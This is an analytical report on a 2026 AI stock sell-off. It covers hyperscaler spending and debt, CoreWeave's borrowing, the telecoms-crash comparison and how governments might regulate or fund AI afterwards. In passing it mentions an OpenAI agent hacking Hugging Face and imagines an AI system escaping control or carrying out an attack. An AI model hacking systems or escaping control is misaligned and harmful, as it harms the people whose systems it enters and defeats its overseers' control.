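Developers would also have less money to rent chips if a recession made businesses cancel AI subscriptions. There was little sign of this up to September. Google's cloud revenue was 103 percent higher than a year earlier, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, was 48 percent higher, according to *Alphabet盘后跌超9%* (罗, 2026), a Chinese business news round-up.

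These effects take time to reach a training run. Companies order chips months ahead, and a large data centre usually takes more than a year to build, so the models of 2027 will mostly run on equipment ordered before the sell-off.

### Which companies can pay from their own cash

Free cash flow is the money a company has left after paying for its operations, buildings and equipment. A company with positive free cash flow can keep building without raising outside money. *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga et al., 2026), a box in the ECB's November review, cites forecasts that America's biggest technology companies could make about $5.5 trillion in capital expenditures by 2030. According to Croucher, the ECB economists also found that free cash flow turned negative this year at most American hyperscalers.

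Charles Fitzgerald (2026) collected the figures for July to September in *Follow the CAPEX*. The Microsoft row comes from 罗 and leaves out equipment the company leases.

| Company | Capital expenditure (billion dollars) | Free cash flow (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | negative |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 39.4 | +18.6 |
| Meta | 34.9 | negative |

In the twelve months to September, the four companies together still had 62 billion dollars left over, down from 209 billion a year earlier.

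Negative free cash flow is less serious than it sounds for the largest hyperscalers, which borrow to grow faster. Alphabet could have eliminated its shortfall by spending 18 percent less that quarter, and it would still have spent about three-quarters more than a year earlier. Part of the shortfall came from a European fine and from inventory of its own chips that it plans to sell. If lenders disappeared, these companies could go on building at something like the pace of early 2026.

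Oracle is in a weaker position. Its debt has reached about 2.5 times its yearly sales, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI debt just hit $350bn*. In October it told investors that its free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of its 2028 financial year, which ends in May 2028. It made that forecast before the December news that OpenAI, a major customer, was behind its revenue targets.

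Much of what the companies owe does not yet count as debt. The ECB put the off-balance-sheet commitments of eight large AI companies at more than 4 trillion dollars in mid-2026, well above the liabilities on their balance sheets, according to Lichtenberg. The Federal Reserve, using a different method and seven companies, counted more than 3 trillion. The totals include contracts that oblige a company to pay whether or not it uses what it has ordered. They also include leases on data centres that have not opened, because American accounting rules do not require a company to record a lease until it starts using the asset. At the end of September, Alphabet had 924 billion dollars of future purchase commitments and another 152 billion of leases that had not begun and other obligations.

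In the short run these commitments probably make AI development less sensitive to share prices, because a company that has promised to pay for chips and buildings gains little by not using them. The danger comes later, for example when Meta starts paying rent on its data centres in Texas in 2028 and Louisiana in 2029. The ECB expects that if earnings have disappointed by then, the debt will gradually appear on balance sheets and credit ratings will suffer. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a study from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing". It warns that the companies set up to own the data centres could struggle to renew their loans, or that lenders could call on guarantees.

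### The smaller cloud companies

Neoclouds such as CoreWeave buy their chips largely with borrowed money and have no advertising or software business to fall back on. CoreWeave owes about 50 billion dollars. In mid-October some of its bonds yielded 15 to 16 percent, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). Insuring 100 dollars of its debt against default cost about 12 dollars a year. Under the usual assumption that lenders recover 40 percent after a default, that price implies a default risk of about 20 percent a year (12/60). The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge extra for bearing the risk. On 5 November the price of the insurance rose to a record, Reuters reported.

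CoreWeave's loan contracts show how trouble at a customer would reduce orders for chips. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that studies company filings, examines seven of them. Each loan pays for equipment for particular customers, and the lender takes its repayments first from what those customers pay. Under one loan, if a customer negotiates a lower price, the repayment schedule stays the same unless the lenders agree to change it, so CoreWeave has to find the difference elsewhere. CoreWeave must repay 11 billion dollars of principal in 2027, up from the 6.2 billion that was due that year as of three months earlier.

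In the first nine months of 2026, CoreWeave raised about 32 billion dollars from lenders, shareholders and customer prepayments. Nearly half, 14.5 billion, came from bonds not secured by particular chips or contracts. The company's chief executive said on 10 November that it would sell no more of these bonds at current yields and did not need to. It expects customers to prepay about 9 billion dollars over three months.

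CoreWeave can still borrow cheaply when a strong customer backs the loan. It expects to pay 7 to 7.5 percent on its next loan, which reportedly relies on a contract with Meta (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave*). That is about half the yield on its distressed bonds. So when lenders become nervous, computing goes to customers like Meta, and a start-up or university with the same need has to pay much more or go without.

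The strain has spread to companies outside the United States. Microsoft is tightening its oversight of some projects by IREN, Amsterdam-based Nebius and London-based Nscale, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters cited. But the neoclouds' troubles alone would not slow frontier AI much. CoreWeave's debt rose by 26 billion dollars in nine months, while the four largest hyperscalers spent more than 515 billion. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" but finds that stress has spread little between markets so far.

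In January, BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged in *Financing the AI boom* that the debt posed moderate risks to the economy and the financial system. They did see a tension, because share prices had run far ahead of the pricing of debt. Their assessment predates the summer rise in American interest rates.

### Development during the sell-off

The four largest hyperscalers spent more than 210 billion dollars between July and September, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their spending plans for 2026 rose from at least 640 billion dollars in January to 720–740 billion in October. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of as much as 828 billion for five companies. Microsoft cut its plan by 5 billion, but only because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late. Charles Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably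 spend 1 trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry slows itself down.

The companies gave these forecasts in late October, before the worst falls in share prices. They normally give their next ones with their annual results in late January and early February, and those will be the first real evidence of whether the sell-off has changed their plans.

Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of 115.8 billion dollars in November, more than double the figure of a year earlier. This is weaker evidence of continued demand than it looks, because customers placed the orders before the sell-off and Nvidia finances some of those customers itself. Its accounts are also under investigation. The company now says it will be "disciplined and selective" in supporting customers, which could reduce orders even if no one else changes their plans.

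AI models kept improving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in its *Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on an index combining many benchmarks, beating the previous record of 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gain equalled about four months of progress. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score. The Bank of England also noted that frontier capabilities had grown since July, particularly in AI agents and open-weight models.

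Developers trained these models on computing capacity they had arranged before October, so the scores can't show how the sell-off will affect later models. But given these scores, it is unlikely that investors sold because the technology had stalled.

### What happened to the internet after the telecoms crash

In the late 1990s American telephone and network companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. They expected enormous demand, partly because WorldCom had spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Andrew Odlyzko estimated that it was really doubling about once a year.

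The companies' capital expenditure roughly halved between 2000 and 2003 as the money ran out, and many of them went bankrupt. According to widely quoted estimates from 2001 and 2002, less than 5 percent of long-distance American fibre was in use. The price of capacity on busy routes such as New York to London fell by around 90 percent within a few years. In 2004 the Indian company VSNL paid 130 million dollars for an undersea network that had cost its American owner, Tyco, more than 2 billion dollars to build.

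Internet traffic kept growing through the telecoms crash, so telecoms share prices in 2002 were a poor guide to the internet's future. Odlyzko estimates that traffic on the main American networks roughly quadrupled between the end of 2000 and the end of 2002, growing about as fast as before the crash. The cable was already in the ground, and its new owners could sell capacity cheaply because they had paid so little for it.

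AI differs from fibre in several ways, and most of them make a crash more damaging. Glass fibre lasts for decades, and an operator can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Chips become outdated much sooner. Alphabet says that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35 percent goes on data centres, which last between 7 and 40 years. If the data centres last 20 years and everything loses value evenly, about 62 of every 100 dollars spent would remain after three years and about 25 after six. A buyer in a bankruptcy sale would get a useful building with a power connection, but the chips would keep losing value.

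There is also much less spare capacity than in 2002. Telecoms companies had laid far more fibre than anyone needed, so internet traffic could grow for years without new investment. Hyperscalers report that demand for computing is still growing very fast, and Microsoft would have spent more this year if the capacity had arrived on time. If investment in chips stopped, a shortage of computing capacity would soon limit AI use.

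Traffic is also the wrong comparison for frontier models because it measures how much people used the internet. Its closest equivalent is how much people use existing AI models. Developing better models is more like developing better network equipment, and the crash did damage that work. Lucent, the American equipment maker that owned the Bell Labs research centre, went from well over 100,000 employees to about 35,000. The telecoms crash suggests that people would keep using AI after a correction, but it gives much less reassurance about research.

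### How many months a cut would cost

A simple calculation gives an idea of the delay. It makes these assumptions:

1. The four largest hyperscalers spend 730 billion dollars in 2026, and their spending stands for the whole industry's.
2. Without a crash, spending grows by 20 percent a year. That adds up to about 5.4 trillion dollars over 2026–30, close to the forecast of 5.5 trillion.
3. In a moderate crash, growth drops from 20 percent to zero, so spending stays at 730 billion a year from 2027.
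4. In a severe crash, spending halves in 2027 and stays there, much as it did in telecoms.
5. Each dollar buys 30 percent more computing power every year, and the share of spending that goes on chips stays constant.
6. Spending is even over the year and produces usable computing at once, and nothing bought from 2027 onwards wears out before 2031.

One unit is the computing power the companies buy in 2026. The table counts only what they add from 2027 on, because what they owned before then is the same in every case.

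| Computing added by the end of | No crash | Growth falls to zero | Spending halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.56 | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| 2028 | 3.99 | 2.99 | 1.50 |
| 2029 | 7.79 | 5.19 | 2.59 |
| 2030 | 13.71 | 8.04 | 4.02 |

Without a crash, the industry adds 3.99 units by the end of 2028. If growth falls to zero, it adds only 2.99 by then. It adds 2.20 units during 2029, so it makes up the missing 1.00 and reaches 3.99 **about five and a half months late**. If spending halves, it reaches 3.99 at the end of 2030, **two years late**.

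The moderate result doesn't depend much on how fast chips improve. The delay would be almost eight months if computing per dollar did not improve, and between four and five months if it improved by 50 percent a year. How fast spending would have grown without the crash matters more. If spending would otherwise have reached 1 trillion dollars in 2027 and kept growing at that pace, holding it at 730 billion would cause a delay of almost 11 months. The delay would start later than the calculation assumes, because companies have already ordered much of what they will install in 2027.

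With zero growth, the industry would add 31 percent less computing in 2028 than without a crash. UBS thought construction pauses could put almost exactly the same share of new American data-centre capacity at risk that year. Local opposition to data centres could therefore slow AI development as much as a fairly serious financial crash.

Models also improve through better methods, so a delay in computing delays what they can do by less. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months over the previous decade. If that rate continued, and developers used the same share of their computing for training, the delay of five and a half months would shrink to two at most. Assuming the same rate is optimistic, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need chips. A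 crash might slow that work too, though developers could protect it by serving fewer customers.

The race would ease only if spending fell a long way and stayed low for years. Even then, the companies would not slow down together. Google trains its models on its own chips and can pay for them out of its advertising profits, while OpenAI rents computing power from companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave that depend on lenders. A severe crash could easily force out some competitors and leave the rest with cheaper chips and more researchers available to hire.

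## Would governments regulate AI more or less?

A moderate correction would delay AI development by months, so governments would still have to decide what to do about increasingly capable models. The clearest evidence of how politicians respond to a crash comes from the United States, where Congress passed a major financial law after each of the last two. It passed no comparable law for the internet after the 2000 crash, although internet companies had led the fall.

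### What Congress did after 2000 and 2008

Share prices fell for more than two years before Congress responded to the dot-com crash, and fraud finally moved it to act. Enron, an energy trader that had hidden debts in off-balance-sheet partnerships, went bankrupt in December 2001. WorldCom admitted in June 2002 that it had misreported billions of dollars of costs. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month. It applies to companies with shares listed in the United States:

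- The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the accounts, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.
- Managers must report each year on the company's internal financial controls, and at larger companies the auditor must check that report.
- Only independent directors may sit on the committee that oversees the audit.
- Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and a new public board supervises them.
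- Companies may not lend money to their own executives, and they must disclose more about off-balance-sheet deals.

In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, Yale law professor Roberta Romano (2005) points out that when the act passed, the S&P 500 had lost more than a third of its value in a year and elections were less than four months away. Only 20 percent of Americans told Gallup that they had a lot of confidence in big business, down from an average of 29 percent over the previous five years. Accountants had defeated a limit on consulting similar to the one in the act less than two years earlier, but they lost their influence when Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed. Senators also cited the falling market as a reason to legislate. "We need to do something to reestablish credibility," said Harry Reid on a day when shares had dropped by almost 300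 points.

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010. It requires large banks to hold more capital and pass regular stress tests, and it stops banks from making most bets with their own money. Traders must settle most standard derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) through clearing houses. The act also tightened the rules for mortgages and credit-rating agencies, and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and a council of regulators to watch for risks to the whole financial system.

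Congress had authorised 700 billion dollars to rescue the financial system, unemployment had reached 10 percent, and the 2008 elections had given the Democrats the presidency and large majorities in both houses. Even so, the bill passed the Senate with 60 votes, the minimum needed to end debate.

Sarbanes-Oxley was enacted 28 months after the S&P 500's 2000 peak, and Dodd-Frank 33 months after its 2007 peak. On that timetable, a law responding to the present sell-off would arrive in 2029, so the lack of one after two months is weak evidence that none will come.

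### Tighter after a crash, looser in the next boom

The IMF economist Jihad Dagher found a similar pattern in *Regulatory Cycles* (2018), which compares ten famous booms and busts, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to Spain's housing crash after 2008. Governments usually loosened financial rules during the boom and tightened them afterwards, often under a new party, because incumbents lost power after nearly every crash. South Korea set up a new financial regulator after its 1997 crisis. Spain made its savings banks, many of them run by politicians, transfer their banking business to new commercial banks. Sweden changed its rules less after its crisis of the early 1990s, possibly because supervision had not weakened during the boom.

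Dagher also found, using World Bank surveys of bank regulation between 2001 and 2011, that countries tightened their rules more when a banking crisis had cost the government more. An AI correction that costs taxpayers nothing should therefore bring a weaker regulatory response than the 2008 financial crisis did.

Dagher chose spectacular crashes, so his cases cannot show what follows an ordinary correction like the American one this autumn. His opening example also gets the order of events wrong. He writes that the South Sea crash led to the Bubble Act, which for about a century stopped people from forming joint-stock companies without Parliament's approval, but Parliament passed the act in June 1720, while prices were still rising, probably to protect the South Sea Company from rivals for investors' money.

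John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that financial rules tighten after a crisis and later loosen because investors are numerous and badly organised, while the financial industry is small, rich and cohesive. A crisis makes it worthwhile for an ambitious politician to organise the investors and pass a law. Once the crisis fades, the industry regains its influence. Regulators then write ambiguous rules to implement it and enforce them half-heartedly, and eventually Congress repeals some of the law. Coffee calls this the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

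According to Coffee (2018), American rules had moved almost entirely towards deregulation since 2012, while Europe seemed better insulated from the backlash against regulation. In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face stricter supervision under Dodd-Frank from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank was below the new threshold, with about $209 billion in assets, shortly before it failed in 2023. In 2025 Congress nearly halved the cap on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding.

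Romano fears the reverse, that bad laws made in a crisis will last. She thinks Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in a panic and ignored research suggesting that several of its main provisions would not help investors. Of the 53 senators who spoke in the main Senate debate, only eight mentioned the independence of audit committees and six mentioned loans to executives. She later described an "Iron Law" in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*. She argues that legislators adopt ready-made solutions that fit the problem badly, and that American checks and balances then make the law very hard to repeal, so each crisis adds more rules.

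Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, replied that Sarbanes-Oxley seemed to have improved how companies were run, though nobody yet had definitive data on whether the benefits exceeded the costs. Coffee accepts that laws passed in crises contain flaws but thinks later amendments usually remove those flaws, along with some of the protection the laws provide. Sarbanes-Oxley is largely intact after twenty years, as Romano would expect. The agencies that enforce Dodd-Frank, however, have less money and narrower powers, which is what Coffee would expect.

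Coffee's argument is more worrying for AI safety. He calls the prevention of systemic risk a "political orphan", because even the groups that usually speak for investors may side with the industry when a rule threatens lending and jobs. Rules against catastrophic misuse of AI have the same weakness, because they protect everybody a little while their costs fall on a few companies that can afford lobbyists.

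### Rules for what failed financially

All these laws governed accounts, banks or the sale of shares. This suggests that governments may respond to a crash by regulating whatever failed financially, but not the technology behind the boom.

The dot-com crash did not produce a wave of internet regulation. In May 2000, two months after the Nasdaq's peak, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked Congress for a law on online privacy. In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon for one. The next month Congress extended a ban on new taxes on internet access. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission freed telephone companies from having to lease most new fibre lines to competitors, arguing that this would encourage them to build. A new president and the attacks of 11 September explain some of this change. The European Union did adopt a directive on electronic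 privacy in July 2002, but the European Commission had proposed it two years earlier, before the worst of the crash.

Romano gives a counterexample. In March 2002 Congress passed a campaign finance law that had been stuck before the Enron scandal. Enron had given money to politicians, but its donations had nothing to do with its bankruptcy. So a crash can help pass an unrelated law if the bill is already written and voters see a connection. Supporters of AI safety testing have proposals ready, but they would have difficulty persuading people that a data-centre company's default had anything to do with dangerous models.

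Different failures would point legislators towards different rules:

| If the correction exposes... | Likely rules | Effect on dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| hidden leases and circular deals | disclosure of commitments and of stakes in customers | almost none |
| losses at private credit funds, insurers or banks | limits on lending, more capital | indirect, through slower building of data centres |
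| false accounts at an AI company | stricter audits, prosecutions | almost none |
| an AI system that escaped control or carried out an attack | safety tests, incident reports, liability | direct |

A company could publish every lease, pass its audit and still release a model that helps criminals break into hospitals. Detecting that danger would require separate safety testing. Asad Ramzanali's proposals for a crash fall mostly in the upper rows of the table. The Regulatory Review also recommends that the Justice Department use existing criminal law against accounting fraud in the AI industry.

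Disclosure could still help AI regulators a little. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than a certain amount of computing. A regulator that knew how much computing each company had ordered for 2028 could plan its inspections better.

US financial rules also spread to other countries. Foreign companies listed in New York had to obey Sarbanes-Oxley. Japan adopted similar rules on internal controls in 2006, and the EU tightened its law on auditors the same year, after the Italian dairy company Parmalat collapsed in an accounting scandal. If an AI correction exposed a fraud, other countries would probably copy the resulting audit rules long before they agreed on tests for frontier models.

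### Extreme votes and divided parliaments

A crash can also affect regulation by changing who sits in parliament. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 general elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014, along with 103 banking crises. Far-right parties won about 6 percent of the vote on average in the five years before a crisis and about 10 percent in the five years after. After allowing for economic growth and inflation, the increase was about 30 percent of the earlier share, which would take a party from 6 to about 8 percent. Far-left parties did not gain in the same way.

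Governments also lost seats to the opposition after the crises since 1950, and parliaments became more divided. Funke and colleagues measured this division as the probability that two members picked at random belong to different parties. In a 100-seat parliament split 60–40 between two parties, it is 0.48. If four parties hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 seats, it is 0.71. One party can pass a law by itself in the 60–40 parliament, but in the four-party parliament the largest party needs a partner, which can insist on weakening the bill or dropping it.

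Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) reported in *The political aftermath of financial crises*, a summary of the research, that street protests more than doubled after a financial crisis. They found little or no such change after ordinary recessions, and a much smaller one even after severe slumps without a banking crisis, in which output shrank by an average of 5.8 percent a year. They also reported that most of the political effects of financial crises disappear within ten years.

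The study excluded stock-market crashes, so it does not cover an AI correction that stays in the stock market. If the damage never reached the banks, the closest comparison would be an ordinary recession, and votes would probably change little. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters punish governments for financial crises because they see the crises as the result of policy failures and favouritism, but excuse slumps caused by wars or oil prices. A German or Korean government might therefore escape some of the blame for an American crash, unless it had encouraged its own citizens to buy AI shares.

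More divided parliaments would tend to leave existing law in place. The EU's AI Act would stay in force, and officials could go on enforcing it without another vote, while countries that had not yet legislated would find it harder to start. Divided parliaments can still pass new laws, however. Britain's 2010 election left no party with a majority, yet the resulting coalition passed a law separating high-street banking from investment banking. Divided parliaments can also deregulate. In November 2025 the largest centre-right group in the European Parliament used far-right votes to cut back the rules on companies' environmental reporting.

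### Softer rules to protect growth

In the first months of a crisis, governments often loosen rules. In October 2008, under pressure from European governments, the body that sets international accounting standards let banks stop marking some assets down to their falling market prices. American standard setters eased a similar rule in April 2009, fifteen months before the Dodd-Frank Act tightened financial regulation. This November, South Korea suspended the collateral rule for people who had borrowed to buy shares.

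Governments may loosen rules again later to create jobs. In 2012, with unemployment above 8 percent, Congress relaxed disclosure rules for young companies through the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act. AI safety rules are similarly easy to postpone because businesses notice the cost of complying immediately, while nobody can identify the accidents the rules prevented.

But governments also soften rules during a boom for fear of missing it. In a 2024 report that helped persuade EU leaders to cut regulation, Mario Draghi, the former president of the ECB, warned that Europe was falling behind the United States, largely in technology. An American crash would weaken that argument, since there would be less to catch up with, but a recession in Europe would provide a stronger one, that cutting regulation would protect jobs. A moderate correction would reduce European output only a little,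 so it would probably not change the pressure on European lawmakers much in either direction.

### The EU has delayed some rules and enforced others

The European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act in November 2025, eleven months before American shares peaked. Member state governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, rules for high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for systems built into products such as toys and lifts will start on 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists tools that sort job applicants' CVs and software that scores exams among the high-risk uses.

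The stated reasons were economic. The Council called the change a step "towards a more competitive European Union". Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has bought time without fixing the problem. The law that made the change also bans, from December 2026, AI tools that create sexual images of real people without their consent.

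The duties on developers of general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI, went ahead on time. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For OpenAI the maximum would be about 1.5 billion dollars. Because the maximum depends on sales, a fall in the company's value would not reduce it. But a fine would hurt a developer much more if it were running out of cash, and a regulator might then hesitate to impose one.

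The EU has few people to enforce its AI Act. Just after an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. The European Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In October, Euronews linked the first real test of the new powers to incidents at AI companies, not to market events (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

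The EU has continued to enforce its AI rules since share prices began to fall. Three weeks after the fall of 14 September, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had promised that the EU would keep enforcing its rules. Critics in Europe were complaining that enforcement was too slow and understaffed. On 2 December, Mätzler still described enforcement as active in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Nothing suggests that the fall of 5 November changed the EU's course, but one month is a short time for an institution that took more than three years to pass the act.

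### South Korea, Britain and China

South Korea has more reason than the EU to regulate the industry lightly, because chips make up so much of its exports and its stock market. Its general AI law, passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. The law requires companies to label AI-generated content, manage the risks of systems used in areas such as health care and lending, and assess the safety of the largest models. Before the sell-off, the government had already promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to adapt.

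The largest fine under South Korea's AI law is 30 million won, or about 23,000 dollars, which OpenAI takes in about every 15 seconds. Weakening the law would do little for Samsung or SK hynix, which sell chips, and the measures the government announced in November dealt with borrowers, short sellers and shareholders. The government's decision on whether to extend the fine-free period, which ends in January 2027 at the earliest, will be more telling. An extension that cited market conditions would be the first clear case of the sell-off softening an AI law.

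Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. After it won, ministers repeatedly delayed the bill and had not published it by the end of 2025, in large part because they wanted growth. In October 2025 the government proposed "AI Growth Labs", where companies could test products with some existing rules temporarily relaxed. Since ministers postponed safety legislation for the sake of growth during a boom, the government is unlikely to speed it up in a slump. On 26 November, after the worst trading days, the Bank of England warned about how AI companies borrow, as the hypothesis about financial failures would predict.

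China has regulated AI piece by piece, with rules on generated content in 2023 and on labelling it in 2025. The government listed a draft of a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it with a vaguer commitment. On 3 November 2026 the national planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The agency gave safety as the reason, but its main job is to promote economic development, so it presumably sees clear rules as compatible with the industry's growth.

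That statement came two days before Wall Street's fall of 5 November, so the fall cannot have caused it. But an index of Chinese AI shares had already lost 40 percent by then. China promised faster legislation during this slump, which is some evidence that a slump need not stop a government from regulating. Democracies with large stock markets may behave differently, though, because the Communist Party does not have to win elections and state money pays for much of Chinese AI.

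### Could falling markets veto regulation?

Many reports blamed the fall of 5 November on the prospect of American limits on data centres. Some people conclude that markets can now block AI regulation, because any politician who proposes a limit will be held responsible for trillions of dollars of losses. This is true only if fear of regulation caused the fall, the fall hurt the people who make the rules, and they backed down as a result.

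Investors disagreed about the cause even at the time. In AsiaOne's *Analysts and investors react to AI market rout* (2026), Shane Oliver, chief economist at the Australian investment company AMP, said that AI shares were already expensive and that the elections had triggered the fall. George Boubouras of K2 Asset Management said that the selling had begun months earlier, over high prices and shrinking free cash flow, and that the election result sped it up. Mark Fuchs, who runs a fund in Singapore, also pointed to the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises since September. Charu Chanana of the Danish bank Saxo noted that both American parties still wanted to lead in AI. She saw some panic in the selling and thought investors' existing positions were making the fall much more violent.

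The pattern of losses that day gives some support to the regulation explanation. Stanciuc reported that Nvidia fell 9.3 percent and AMD 17.3 percent, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2 to 4 percent. Limits on building would restrain the hyperscalers, but they would keep the cash they could not spend, while suppliers such as Nvidia and AMD would lose sales. The same pattern would appear, however, if investors expected the hyperscalers to spend less soon for reasons of their own.

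Markets have forced governments to retreat before. In autumn 2022 the British prime minister Liz Truss abandoned most of her tax cuts within four weeks, after investors sold British government bonds. In April 2025 Trump paused most of his new tariffs a week after announcing them, as American bond yields rose. In both cases the government's borrowing costs were rising. But on 5 November 2026 American government bond yields fell, so the sell-off hurt shareholders but made it slightly cheaper for the government to borrow.

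No one has clearly backed down, either. Trump opposed limits on data centres before the fall, and the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. Much of the pressure for limits is local, from people who care more about their electricity bills than about Nvidia's share price. In July 2002 senators cited a falling market as a reason to pass a law, because they thought investors had lost trust in company accounts and wanted stricter rules. When investors blame a fall on limits to data-centre building, politicians have a reason to avoid such rules instead. The effect of a falling market on regulation therefore depends on whether people think rules would restore confidence or destroy profits, and an accounting scandal at a large AI company could quickly shift opinion towards stricter rules.

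Concern about investors' losses should restrain regulators less in Brussels than in Washington or Seoul, because European rules mostly affect American companies, in which European households have relatively little money invested. EU officials have more to fear from American pressure to relax their rules, and that pressure would probably grow if American technology companies were struggling.

A veto could also go unnoticed if officials drop proposals that nobody outside their ministry has heard of. The EU's rules for high-risk AI, now postponed until December 2027, should provide a more visible test. The Commission proposed the last delay about nine months before the old deadline, so if it wants another, it will probably have to say so by the spring of 2027, and it will have to give its reasons.

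## Would governments spend more or less on AI capacity of their own?

Regulating AI costs a government little, but data centres, chips and models cost billions, and most governments expect private companies to pay the larger share. A crash would change what those companies can afford, what the equipment costs, and how much governments can borrow.

A crash could lead governments to spend more on their own AI capacity, mainly because chips, data centres and engineers would be cheaper. If the hyperscalers ordered fewer chips, Nvidia would need other customers, and the creditors of failed cloud companies would sell data centres for whatever they could get. VSNL, which bought Tyco's undersea cables cheaply in 2004, was about a quarter owned by the Indian government. Engineers laid off in California might accept a salary that a public laboratory in Toulouse or Seoul could pay. Officials might also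 worry about depending on an American supplier that could go bankrupt or abandon small markets. And governments trying to prop up a weak economy might choose AI infrastructure as a stimulus project.

A crash could also make governments spend less. Tax revenue would fall, unemployment benefits would cost more, and lenders might demand higher interest. Private partners would pull out. Opposition politicians would ask why taxpayers should buy into an industry whose investors had just lost trillions.

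Governments would probably face losses before they could buy equipment cheaply. A private partner can withdraw within weeks, but equipment gets really cheap only after companies default. VSNL bought its cables more than four years after the market's peak, and a government that waited that long for AI chips would be buying old ones.

### The main programmes and who pays for them

The EU figures below date from the second half of 2026, and the others from between 2024 and early 2026.

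| | Public money announced | Known spending | Private share | American links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU "gigafactories" | 10 billion euros, of which about 2 billion is firm | none on computing time until a centre is running | about two-thirds | chips; hyperscalers may be major customers |
| South Korea | about 10 trillion won (7.5 billion dollars) in the 2026 budget | unclear | more than 70% of the national computing centre | Nvidia chips |
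| Japan | over 10 trillion yen (about 65 billion dollars) for chips and AI by 2030 | about 1.7 trillion yen pledged to the chipmaker Rapidus by 2025 | about a tenth at Rapidus | IBM's chip technology |
| Britain | about 2 billion pounds for 2026–30 | 225 million pounds on one supercomputer, from an earlier budget | over nine-tenths, counting 31 billion pounds that American companies pledged | Microsoft, Google, Nvidia |
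| India | 104 billion rupees (1.25 billion dollars) for 2024–29 | less than a tenth by March 2026 | companies own the chips, and the state pays up to 40% of the rent | chips |
| Gulf states | no published total | unclear | varies by project | chips under US export licences; OpenAI as a customer |

Announced sums are a poor guide to what governments spend, which is often less. India budgeted 20 billion rupees for its programme in the year to March 2026, then cut that to 8 billion while the boom was at its height. A shortfall in 2027 would therefore not necessarily be a result of the crash.

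Japan relies least on private money. The state supplies about nine-tenths of the funding for Rapidus, a chipmaker set up in 2022 to produce advanced chips in Japan, so a loss of investor confidence could do it little harm. But the government also planned in late 2025 to give about 1 trillion yen over five years to a new company, led by SoftBank and the start-up Preferred Networks, that would build a Japanese model. The plan is meant to make Japan less reliant on American AI, but SoftBank's own finances depend on OpenAI, and its shares fall when OpenAI's prospects worsen, as they did on 4 December.

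South Korea's plan to fund AI depends partly on its banks. In 2025 the government announced a fund of 150 trillion won for advanced industries over five years, with about 30 trillion for AI. Private investors are to supply half, and the five largest financial groups pledged about 10 trillion won each. These groups are also the main contributors to November's stabilisation fund for share prices. The two commitments compete for the same money, although the pledges to the stabilisation fund are only about a fifth as large.

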